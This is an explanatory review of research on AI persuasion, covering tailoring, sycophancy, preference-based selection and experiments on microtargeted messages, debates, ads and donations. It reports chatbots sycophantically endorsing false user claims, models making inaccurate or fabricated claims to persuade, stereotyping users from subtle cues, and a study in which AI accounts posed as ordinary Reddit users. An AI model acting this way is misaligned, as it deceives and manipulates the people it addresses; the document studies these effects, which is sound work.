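# How AI systems use people's existing beliefs and stereotypes to persuade them

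## Three ways an AI system can use what its audience believes

Generative AI systems produce text, images or speech on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write new text a small piece at a time. Campaigns and advertisers use chatbots to draft messages, and people ask them directly about politics, health and other people.

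Much of the text that AI systems write goes to people who already have a view on its subject. A person's prior is what they believe before seeing a message, and how strongly they believe it. Priors include accurate beliefs, mistakes, moral commitments and prejudices about other groups, so a system whose output fits its audience's priors may reinforce the prejudices along with the rest. Output can fit those priors through tailoring, sycophancy or selection, which are easy to confuse because each can leave readers with a message they find agreeable.

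### Tailoring, sycophancy and selection

In an invented example, a campaign group wants the government to issue more work visas to immigrants and hopes to persuade two people. Ana owns a restaurant and cannot find cooks. Paul is retired, goes to church every week and thinks immigration has been too high for years.

The group has a language model write to both of them. Ana's letter is about unfilled jobs and Paul's is about the duty to welcome strangers, but both letters ask for more visas. This is tailoring, which means fitting a message's argument or style to its recipient while keeping its conclusion fixed. It is also called personalization or customization. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes a customized message as one whose arguments suit the target's characteristics, values or beliefs. Tailoring by recorded traits such as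 age, gender, party or personality is called microtargeting. A system can also tailor a message to the prior itself, without a list of traits. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some of their models each participant's starting opinion and the participant's written reasons for it.

Suppose Paul tells a chatbot that immigration doubled last year, when in this invented country it fell slightly. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with him, and it also agrees with Ana if she says that immigration collapsed. Its answer changes to match what each person believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as siding with the position a user states or hints at, even where the facts or good judgement point the other way. In a simple example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025),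 a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. That paper treats flattering the user as a separate behaviour, since a chatbot can praise someone's mathematical talent whether or not it accepts the sum. Sycophancy doesn't require a persuader, since the chatbot can agree with Paul even if nobody wants him to believe that immigration doubled.

One rule in the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, gives a usable line between tailoring and sycophancy. Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not vary with how a user phrases the question. The assistant may acknowledge or empathize with the user's stance, but should not change its own stance solely to agree. So a chatbot could begin its reply to Paul by mentioning how fast his town has changed, and still give him the same figure it gives Ana.

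The distinction is less clear when a message keeps its conclusion but leaves out every fact the reader would dislike. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts leaving out relevant concerns as one way a response can endorse a claim, along with explicit agreement, hedging that amounts to agreement, and giving way under pressure.

Selection requires no knowledge of individual readers such as Ana or Paul. Suppose the group shows twenty versions of its message to the general public, counts the likes, and pays to spread the three most popular. The next week it writes variations on those three. If people tend to like what they already agree with, the surviving messages will drift towards public opinion after a few rounds. A market can do the same without any one organisation running the contest, because pages that draw readers make money and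 are copied, while the others close. Selection can also change what a message argues for. A page owner who cares only about likes will end up publishing calls for fewer visas if those calls get more likes.

Which outputs get selected depends on how they are scored. The score may measure approval, through ratings, stated preferences or thumbs-ups; engagement, through observed behaviour such as clicks, shares, watch time and return visits; or something else, such as predicted belief change. In one procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model produce at least twelve candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, then sent the one that a second model predicted would change the participant's belief most. A reply that only endorsed Paul's present opinion should score badly under this procedure, because it would leave his opinion unchanged, though it might score very well if replies were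 selected for likes.

### Training on human preferences

Selection also takes place during the training of most chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and developers then train it to give responses that people prefer. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. A wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that people would pick the higher-scoring answer. (In the most widely used formula, a gap of one point corresponds to about a 73% chance.) The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Optimization pressure is how strongly this process pushes outputs towards high scores, and developers usually limit it with a penalty for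 straying far from the original model. Alternatively, they can leave the chatbot unchanged, draw several answers to each request and send only the best-scoring one; drawing more answers increases the pressure. Shapira and colleagues stress that a reward learned from comparisons reflects the preferences of the people who supplied them. If those people favoured answers that agreed with them, the reward model will score agreement highly. Further optimization can then amplify this bias, under conditions that Shapira and colleagues derive formally.

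Selection in training is thus one possible cause of sycophancy in conversation. The chatbot may agree with Paul because many people preferred agreeable answers during its training, though none of them were asked about immigration.

### When agreement is the right answer

If immigration had in fact doubled, "yes" would be the correct reply to Paul, and a chatbot that argued with him would be making a different mistake. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* calls agreement with a correct claim genuine agreement, which differs from sycophantic agreement only in that the user's claim is true. Tailoring can be acceptable too, because Ana does need cooks and a letter that mentions this does not wrong her.

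For this reason, how often a model agrees with its users is a poor measure of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses what users claim, prefer or think of themselves when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted it. Before judging a response, they label the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or religious, or unverifiable. They also treat strongly challenging a valid claim as an error in the opposite direction. The value-based label is important for subjects like immigration. If Paul believes that a country owes more to its own poor than to foreigners, statistics can't refute his view, and a chatbot can help him state it clearly without being sycophantic.

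Another complication is that what a user says can be evidence. If Paul mentions that he processed visa applications for thirty years and that officials routinely ignored a certain rule, a sensible listener would take the claim more seriously than before. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, criticizes tests that count every changed answer as a failure, since the change may be a rational update on new information. Evaluators must then judge how far the answer should have moved. Even the matched-user test, which compares a model's answers to users who differ only in their belief, needs such a judgement before a difference between the answers counts as a fault.

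### Stereotypes about others and stereotypes about the audience

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) defines stereotypes as overgeneralizations about a person's characteristics based on their demographic group. Stereotypes can enter AI persuasion from two sides.

Someone may hold a stereotype about other people, such as that immigrants are criminals. An AI system can write a message that appeals to the stereotype, a chatbot can confirm it, and competition for likes can favour posts that repeat it. Most of the people the stereotype harms take no part in the exchange.

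A system may also hold a stereotype about Paul. It might treat his age as a sign that he needs short words, or his churchgoing as a sign that he dislikes foreigners. Here the reader is the person at risk. Neplenbroek and colleagues study a form of this called implicit personalization, in which a model picks up demographic information about its user from subtle cues in the conversation. In their example, a man talks about clothing design and the model takes him for a woman. He sees the resulting answers but not the guess behind them.

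Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) draw a similar contrast in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* between first-person fairness, towards the user in the chat, and third-person fairness, towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as job applicants. To study first-person fairness, they give a chatbot the same request under different user names and compare the responses. If the chatbot tended to steer Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine, it would be applying a stereotype about its audience, even if neither user held that stereotype.

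An AI system can also stereotype its reader and appeal to a stereotype about others at the same time. Suppose a campaign's software assumes Paul is xenophobic because he is old and religious, and sends him a letter about immigrant crime. It has used a stereotype about Paul to choose a stereotype about immigrants to send him, which he may not hold. An experiment that tests whether models write different messages for old and young readers can detect the assumption about Paul, but it can't show whether the letter matched his beliefs.

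### Prejudice-congruent content

Content is belief-congruent when it fits something its audience already believes, whatever the subject. Prejudice-congruent content, a much smaller class, affirms or presupposes a negative or limiting generalization that its audience already holds about a social group. The sum 18 − 12 = 5 isn't about a social group. Paul's false belief that immigration doubled is about a quantity, so a chatbot that confirms it misleads him without endorsing any claim about what immigrants are like.

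Paul's opinion that the country should admit fewer people is not a prejudice by this definition either, though it may rest on one, or on housing costs. Argyle and colleagues distinguish attitudes to a policy from attitudes to groups of people, and regard negative attitudes and stereotypes about groups as the target of research on prejudice reduction. A message that changes Paul's opinion on visas could leave his opinion of immigrants unchanged.

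Presupposing is harder to spot than affirming. If Paul asks which districts to avoid now that so many immigrants have moved in, an AI system that simply lists districts accepts his premise without mentioning immigrants. "Limiting" covers generalizations that sound kind, such as the idea that immigrant women are naturally suited to cleaning and care work.

Accurate statistics about groups can inform people or play on their stereotypes. OpenAI's Model Spec requires the assistant to report average scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, by ethnicity when a user asks, and to note that many underlying factors influence the differences. It classes a refusal as a violation. It also forbids giving a pupil named Maria a lower mark than a pupil named Mike for an identical proof. An average describes a set of test results, but it becomes a prejudice when someone reads it as the nature of the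 group or applies it to Maria. A persuader can choose true figures to encourage that reading, and reasonable people will disagree about some of the resulting messages.

A model that tends to agree with false claims in general may well agree with prejudiced ones too, but it may do so less often, because developers train models specifically against offensive statements. Research on agreement can establish how often models agree with prejudiced claims only by testing them on such claims.

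### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers test whether a message persuades people by randomly assigning them to groups. The treatment group reads the message or talks to the chatbot, while the control group gets nothing or something irrelevant. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the message. Without a control group, a researcher could mistake the effect of that week's news, or of answering the same question twice, for persuasion.

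Suppose both groups rate their support for more work visas from 0 to 100. Afterwards the treatment group averages 48 and the control group 43. The effect is the difference between these averages, 5 percentage points, which is the main measure that Hackenburg and colleagues use. To measure the effect of tailoring, the experiment needs another group that reads a generic message with the same conclusion. If that group averages 47, tailoring added one point and the other four came from having a decent argument.

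Argyle and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on immigration with US participants. They asked each person three questions, about border spending, the number of immigrants and visa sponsorship by businesses. They then assigned each person to a persuasive message, a persuasive conversation or a control about board games, and asked the same questions again. Asking before and after gives a more precise estimate because it accounts for each person's starting point. They combined the answers into a scale on which a person could move by at most two units, so a shift of 0.1 units equals 5 percentage points.

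Other studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions spread around the average. If the standard deviation on the 0–100 scale is 25 points, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment about universal basic income, uses this unit for an index built from several questions. Standard deviations make it possible to compare studies with different scales, but the same 5-point shift looks larger in a group whose members think alike than in a divided one.

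An average can also hide people whose views moved the other way, and an effect measured minutes after a conversation may fade within weeks. Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) treats attitude change and behaviour, such as signing a petition, as separate outcomes that need separate measurements.

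An easier method is to ask people how persuasive they found a message. However, their rating of the message can change without any change in their opinion on the issue. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) record both ratings and opinion change for a chatbot that receives its users' heart rate and pupil size. They reason that someone who learns of such a tactic may think worse of the persuader without being any less persuaded by the argument.

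Ratings can also mislead about which messages are most persuasive. The readers who rate a letter highly may well be those whose views it changed most, but this only compares readers of the same letter. It doesn't show that the letter with the highest average rating changes its readers' views most.

Prior beliefs widen the gap between how convincing people find a message and how much it changes their minds. Ana may call a letter in favour of more visas the most convincing thing she has read all year, but her support was already 95 out of 100, so it can rise by at most five points. Paul may find the same letter irritating and rate it two out of seven, yet move from 20 to 28. A campaign that chose its letters by Ana's ratings would select letters that appeal to people who already agree with it.

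## Survey experiments on arguments tailored to the individual

Tailoring can help a persuader only if people differ in which arguments move them most. Suppose a letter about unfilled jobs raises support for more visas by 6 points among business owners and 4 among churchgoers, while a letter about welcoming strangers raises it by 4 among business owners and 6 among churchgoers. If the audience is half business owners and half churchgoers, sending everyone the same letter raises support by 5 points on average, and sending each group its better letter raises it by 6. A campaign that guesses each reader's group at random also gains only 5 points on average. If the jobs letter worked best on everyone, the campaign would gain nothing from knowing which group each reader belongs to.

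Many people who write about persuasion expect tailoring to make a large difference. Argyle and colleagues cite a textbook that treats fitting the message to the receiver as perhaps the most important lesson about persuasion. Until recently, a person had to write each version, which limited both experimenters and campaigns. A language model can write a new version for each reader almost instantly, so researchers can now test tailoring on thousands of people.

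### Matched advertisements and debates with GPT-4

Some early evidence that tailoring can work came from advertisements matched to personality. In experiments from 2024, researchers asked GPT-3 to write one iPhone advert for someone extraverted and enthusiastic and another for someone reserved and quiet. People who scored higher on extraversion in a questionnaire tended to prefer the first advert. Matching to openness to new experience also worked, but matching to agreeableness did not. The researchers tested 33 such effects across phones, trainers, exercise, climate policy and a weekend in Rome, and 20 were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce.

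These experiments each had 120 to 471 participants and measured what people thought of the messages or how much they said they would spend. In the last one, ChatGPT wrote adverts for 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had. Participants whose first advert for the Rome weekend was tailored rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those whose first was generic, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For trainers, neither difference was significant. None of the participants bought anything, and the researchers did not compare opinions on climate policy before and after the political appeals.

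Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, considered it well established that political adverts matched to a person's personality are more persuasive. They tested in three studies whether a pop-up warning would remove this advantage, and found that it did not.

The most cited experiment on opinions comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people debated questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each debate lasted ten minutes, and the opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model and now several generations old. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people argued for a view they did not hold. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender,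 age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use this information. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The researchers analysed the odds that a person would finish closer to the opponent's side, meaning the chance of ending above a given point on the scale divided by the chance of ending at or below it. When GPT-4 had the personal data, these odds were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people without such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This odds ratio of 1.812 means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of comparisons (1.812/2.812), excluding ties. In the other three conditions, people tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they were arguing, so part of the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was that it avoided this shift.

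The effect of tailoring is measured by comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. Its odds were 81.2% higher than a human opponent's with the data and 21.9% higher without it, an advantage of 48.7% from the data (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487). The original article called this difference significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this claim resulted from a calculation error. The 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. They now advise caution in crediting GPT-4's success to personalization, and earlier articles that cite the experiment as proof that personalization worked are out of date.

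### Generic messages that did as well

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared GPT-4's tailored messages with the best generic message the model could write. The experiment had 8,587 participants and covered digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. A web application inserted between one and nine of a participant's demographic and political traits into the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a 200-word message in real time.

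Compared with a control group, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain. Each additional trait known about the reader added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. On two of the four issues the generic message was significantly more persuasive, moving opinion by 11.94 points on China and 8.37 on NATO, compared with 7.29 and 5.62 for the tailored message. Readers noticed the tailoring to some extent. They were 4.3 points more likely to say that a tailored message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, and 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written it.

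Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have been accurate on average but wrong for most individuals, since a message aimed at the typical Democrat can strike an actual Democrat as a stereotype. A better model might make tailoring more useful if the problem was GPT-4's inaccuracy, but not if everyone responds to the same arguments. Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment could not rule out benefits from AI personalization. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed, since they had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and said they expected other experiments to find gains.

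Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain, in experiments with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. Every message argued against the participant's starting position. The messages and conversations typically moved opinion by between 2.5 and 4 points, and a single tailored message did about as well as a single generic one. (Motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot encourages people to find their own reasons to change, was often the weakest approach.)

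The researchers also checked how tailoring had changed the text. They mapped the messages so that similar texts lay close together, and the tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters. They then had a model summarize each message's main argument in one sentence. The summaries of the tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, so GPT-4 had presented much the same case in different words. This makes it less surprising that readers responded to both in much the same way.

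Argyle and colleagues came closest to measuring attitudes towards groups, by asking participants whether people on the other side of the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, participants who read a single message moved towards their opponents' position without coming to respect them more. These questions measured feelings about political opponents, not about immigrants. Salvi and colleagues, and Hackenburg and Margetts, measured opinions on policies and other public questions, so their experiments give no direct evidence on messages that appeal to a reader's prejudice.

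### Nineteen models and 707 issues

A small benefit from tailoring is hard to detect with only a few thousand people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, because people could take part in more than one experiment. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

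The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they only added the participant's starting opinion and reasons to the prompt. In the second, they trained some models further on especially persuasive conversations, about half of which came with a profile of the participant. The profile included the participant's starting opinion and reasons, plus nine other items such as age, gender, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they also used a reward model to pick the chatbot's most promising reply, and gave it such a profile a random half of the time.

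Across all methods, personalization increased opinion change by 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved opinion by 8.5 points, so personalization made them about 5% more persuasive. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that personalization has some effect, but no single method added more than one point. Most of the other changes the researchers tried had a larger effect.

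| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods combined | +0.43 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | +1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, against the basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-source models | +2.32 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, against a 200-word message from it | +2.94 |
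| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, against the August 2024 version | +3.50 |

In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In two of the alternatives, they told it to use moral reframing, which means arguing from values the listener already holds, or deep canvassing, which means first drawing out the listener's views. Both strategies tailor the argument without a database, and both did significantly worse than the basic prompt. The researchers warn against concluding that these strategies fail in general. People may find them less convincing when a machine uses them, for example because they see it as less empathic.

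The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best, seemingly because it produced more checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims in the conversations for each prompt and found that each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not appear to explain the added persuasion, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

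If people differed greatly in which arguments move them, a profile should have added more than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways. But a chatbot without a profile still reads what the participant types and can answer that person's objections. The 0.43 points are therefore what a profile adds to a conversation that is already responsive, and the total benefit of responding to someone as an individual could be larger.

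### Messages tailored to the wrong person

A tailored message usually differs from a generic one in other ways besides how well it fits the reader. The model has had a longer prompt, and its text may mention faith, family or retirement, which could make it more vivid or more awkward for any reader. To separate these effects from the effect of fit, researchers send some people a message tailored to somebody else. If correctly tailored messages are more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones, the fit itself matters. A campaign, however, needs to know whether correctly tailored messages are also more persuasive than generic ones, because it could send generic ones instead.

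Hackenburg and Margetts tested correctly tailored, wrongly tailored and generic messages. On NATO, correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by only 0.96. Comparing just those two groups would have suggested that tailoring works well, but the generic message moved opinion by 8.37 points. On digital privacy, correctly and wrongly tailored messages each moved opinion by about 8 points, against 6.37 for the generic message. That difference was not significant, and any advantage the tailored messages had didn't come from matching the reader, since the wrongly tailored ones did about as well. The same doubt applies to the early iPhone adverts, since extraverts may have preferred the extravert's version partly because the alternative put them off.

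The effect of a mismatch matters in practice because campaigns have imperfect data and will tailor some letters wrongly. Suppose a correctly tailored letter gains 5 points, a generic letter 4 and a wrongly tailored one 2. A campaign that tailors correctly for a share *p* of its readers gains an average of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) points, so tailoring beats the generic letter only if *p* is above two thirds.

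*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested how tailoring posts to the reader affected real donations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts for six cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone else. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

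In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, but wrongly tailored posts raised less. Among participants who gave anything, the share of donations that went to correctly tailored posts was 3.8 percentage points larger than the share that went to wrongly tailored ones. In the second experiment, correctly tailored posts raised more than the other two kinds, which raised about the same amount. On average, a correctly tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, a generic post 11.1% and a wrongly tailored post 11.0%.

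Taken alone, the persuasiveness ratings in the second experiment suggest the opposite, that tailoring doesn't help even when it fits the reader and hurts when it doesn't. Participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7 on average, its generic posts 4.94 and its mismatched posts 4.55.

Two features of the design limit what a fundraiser can conclude from the study. The bonus was a fixed amount, so giving more to one charity left less for the others, and a better post may have redirected money without increasing the total. The mismatches were also extreme. An older, religious, right-leaning man received a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman, whereas errors in a real database would often affect only one trait.

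### Context, style and warmth in 2026

Newer experiments test which ways of adapting to a person make an AI system more persuasive. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) separated what a chatbot emphasizes from how it talks. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For some participants, it matched its manner of speaking to their personality, framed its arguments to suit their demographic traits and values, or did both. The framing did not change the evidence or its order.

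Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect on the rankings. Fitting the arguments to the person raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation (95% interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). Participants who heard the fitted arguments said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, likeable or trustworthy, so a survey of user satisfaction would probably have missed the effect. Since nobody heard arguments framed for another person, the experiment can't separate the effect of the match from the effect of having more concrete arguments.

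A tailored context can also hinder persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 407 people in Britain read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than those in the earlier experiments, argued against experts' recommendation to set aside money for risks. Because the city did not exist, participants had no prior opinion for the assistant to tailor its arguments to. Some versions of the assistant explained their points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis.

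The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only references to the participant's background, or only warmth, reduced its effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. Adding both made no significant difference. With each style of assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had at first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references may have diluted the case, since they added about 21 words to the answers but nothing about flooding. The separate penalties for context and warmth were no longer significant when the analysis took length and readability into account, although it could not fully separate length and readability from the tailoring. This may also explain the contrast with the stocks. Which stock someone should prefer depends partly on what they value, so a profile can indicate which considerations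 to stress, whereas comparing a flood barrier to a saucepan gives a keen cook no further reason to doubt the experts.

Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo participants' heart rate and pupil size, measured by a virtual reality headset. Twenty-four participants each had four conversations in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they had chosen. In the first two, before they knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side, on a seven-point scale, when it had the readings than when it did not. Participants moved towards its side in 53% of the conversations with readings and 26% of those without.

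These effects would be large if they held up in a bigger sample, but the readings themselves may not have caused them. Along with the readings, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it then asked fewer questions. Giving it another participant's heart rate with the same instructions would show whether it had responded to the person or had only become more assertive.

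### Why the experiments disagree

One possible reason is that demographic traits such as age or party reveal little about why someone holds an opinion. A person's values may reveal more, as the experiment with stocks suggests. But this can't be the full explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models participants' own reasons, which are even more specific, and persuasion increased by less than a point.

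The quality of the generic message probably matters more. The generic advert for the Rome weekend came from a one-line request with no instruction to be persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailoring with the best untargeted message GPT-4 could produce. Length may also matter. The charity posts had at most 280 characters, and GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of its debates. With room for very few arguments, choosing the right one could make the message more persuasive. In a nine-minute conversation, a chatbot can offer many arguments without having to predict which will appeal.

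The results conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The early adverts did well mainly on ratings, and people may rate a message highly because it feels meant for them. But ratings don't always make tailoring look more effective. In the second donation experiment and the experiment with stocks, people's choices changed but their ratings barely did.

Sample size explains much of the remaining disagreement between these studies. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences between their messages of about 1.5 points or more. The number of participants an experiment needs grows with the square of the precision it requires, so a design like theirs would need about (1.5/0.43)², or 12, times as many people, more than 20,000 per experiment, to detect the 0.43-point gain found in the larger study. Their finding of no clear gain is therefore compatible with that result.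 Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the two conditions that isolate tailoring. With samples that small, only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance, so significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the benefit.

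## Tests in advertising and everyday chatbot use

Participants in a survey experiment are paid to read a message or talk to a chatbot, so nearly all of them take in the argument. A campaign can't count on that, because its advertisement competes with everything else on someone's phone and a platform's software decides who sees it. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something other than politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes experiments in which AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, but sees no evidence of similar success outside experiments.

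### Advertisements for a mountain trail

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. They asked GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 to write ads promoting newspaper articles to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. Unlike Meta's own ad-writing model, these general-purpose models had not been trained on advertising results. Some first drafts addressed the audience outright and others showed no tailoring, so the researchers sorted the drafts into three strategies and had the models write new ads with each.

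Linguistic personalization changes the tone or form of address, as in an ad that opened with "Fellow adventurers (55+)". Conceptual personalization adds a theme that isn't in the advertised article but supposedly suits the audience, such as nostalgia for older readers. Contextual personalization emphasizes something already in the article. For example, an ad for a hiking article might emphasize endurance to men and scenery to women. The models had only the reader's gender or age to work with, so any tailoring had to rely on generalizations about that group.

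GPT-4o scored 780 ads, and the researchers chose the best ones for a single article about walking the GR20 trail across Corsica. The four audiences, all in Britain, each saw five variants with the same photograph: one with no text, one with generic text, and three that each used one of the strategies. Each variant ran for three days on a budget of €20 a day. The researchers counted any interaction, such as a like, share, comment or save, as engagement.

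| Audience | No text | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

The researchers' statistical analysis compared each variant with the photograph alone and found that none of the strategies raised engagement significantly. Across the four audiences in the table, about 22% of the people who saw a tailored ad responded, compared with about 21% of those who saw either the generic ad or the photograph alone. Chance could produce this gap, but it is also roughly the size one would expect from the survey estimate of 0.43 points, a gain of about 5%, so the test can't rule out a small benefit.

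The analysis also indicated that linguistic personalization reduced engagement among older adults. In the campaign aimed at them, the linguistically personalized ad did worse than the other ads with text, but about as well as the photograph alone.

Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because Meta's A/B testing tool does not run a true randomized experiment. The tool divides the audience into separate groups, one for each ad, but Meta's software then selects who in each group sees the ad, favouring people predicted to respond. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 women, 200 of them keen walkers, and the budget is enough to reach 600 women in each. If the software shows the first ad to all 200 walkers in its group and the second to only 100, the first will probably get more likes, even if every woman would have reacted the same way to both ads.

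The results therefore measure what an advertiser gets for its money, which depends on both the text and Meta's choice of viewers. Tailoring did slightly better on this measure. For each audience, the cheapest of three tailored ads cost one to three cents less per interaction than the generic ad, although using only the best of the three biases the comparison in favor of tailoring.

The researchers also surveyed 800 people, 200 from each audience, showing them the ads with text and asking which one appealed to them most. Men, women and young adults chose the generic ad more often than any other, though it had not done better on Meta. More people in these groups chose one of the three tailored ads than chose the generic one, so the result partly reflects a split vote. Older adults liked the conceptual ad best themselves, but thought that other people like them would prefer the linguistic one,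 which had the weakest text for that audience.

### Wording that changes who sees an ad

Tailoring had a clearer effect on who saw the ads than on how people responded. El Fraihi and colleagues ran the ads again without specifying an audience, using 30 identical copies of each, and compared their viewers with those of the photograph alone. Men made up 62.7% of the photograph's viewers. When the text addressed women, that share fell about 8 percentage points, to 54.4%. The other two ads for women shifted it by about 4 points each, and addressing men raised it by only 1.5 points.

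The results for age were less consistent. An ad that stressed the parts of the article likely to interest young adults raised their share of viewers from 41% to 49%, while the other two strategies had no significant effect. Tailoring to older adults backfired, as they made up 14% of the photograph's viewers but only 8% of the viewers of the linguistic and conceptual ads. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's software did not associate the article with older people, and that the added wording may have made the ad look less relevant to everyone else without creating that association.

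An advertiser can therefore steer an ad towards some groups through its wording, without selecting them in Meta's settings. In the same way, a text that appeals to a prejudice might reach the people who hold it. The experiment did not test this, since the ads were about a hiking trail and the researchers recorded only the viewers' age and gender.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

Unlike people scrolling past an ad, users who post an opinion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards the successful comment a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users. They described the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished extended abstract.

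For the personalized comments, a language model read up to 100 of the poster's latest posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models used these guesses to write 16 candidate replies, and a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament. Generic comments went through the same process without the guesses. A third set came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas.

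Personalized comments earned a delta 18.0% of the time (95% interval 13% to 25%) and generic ones 16.8% (12% to 23%). These intervals are too wide for the experiment to have detected a modest benefit from tailoring. The third set of comments, written by a model trained on what the community had rewarded before, earned a delta only 9.0% of the time. This condition used one model while the others combined three, so the training may not explain the lower rate.

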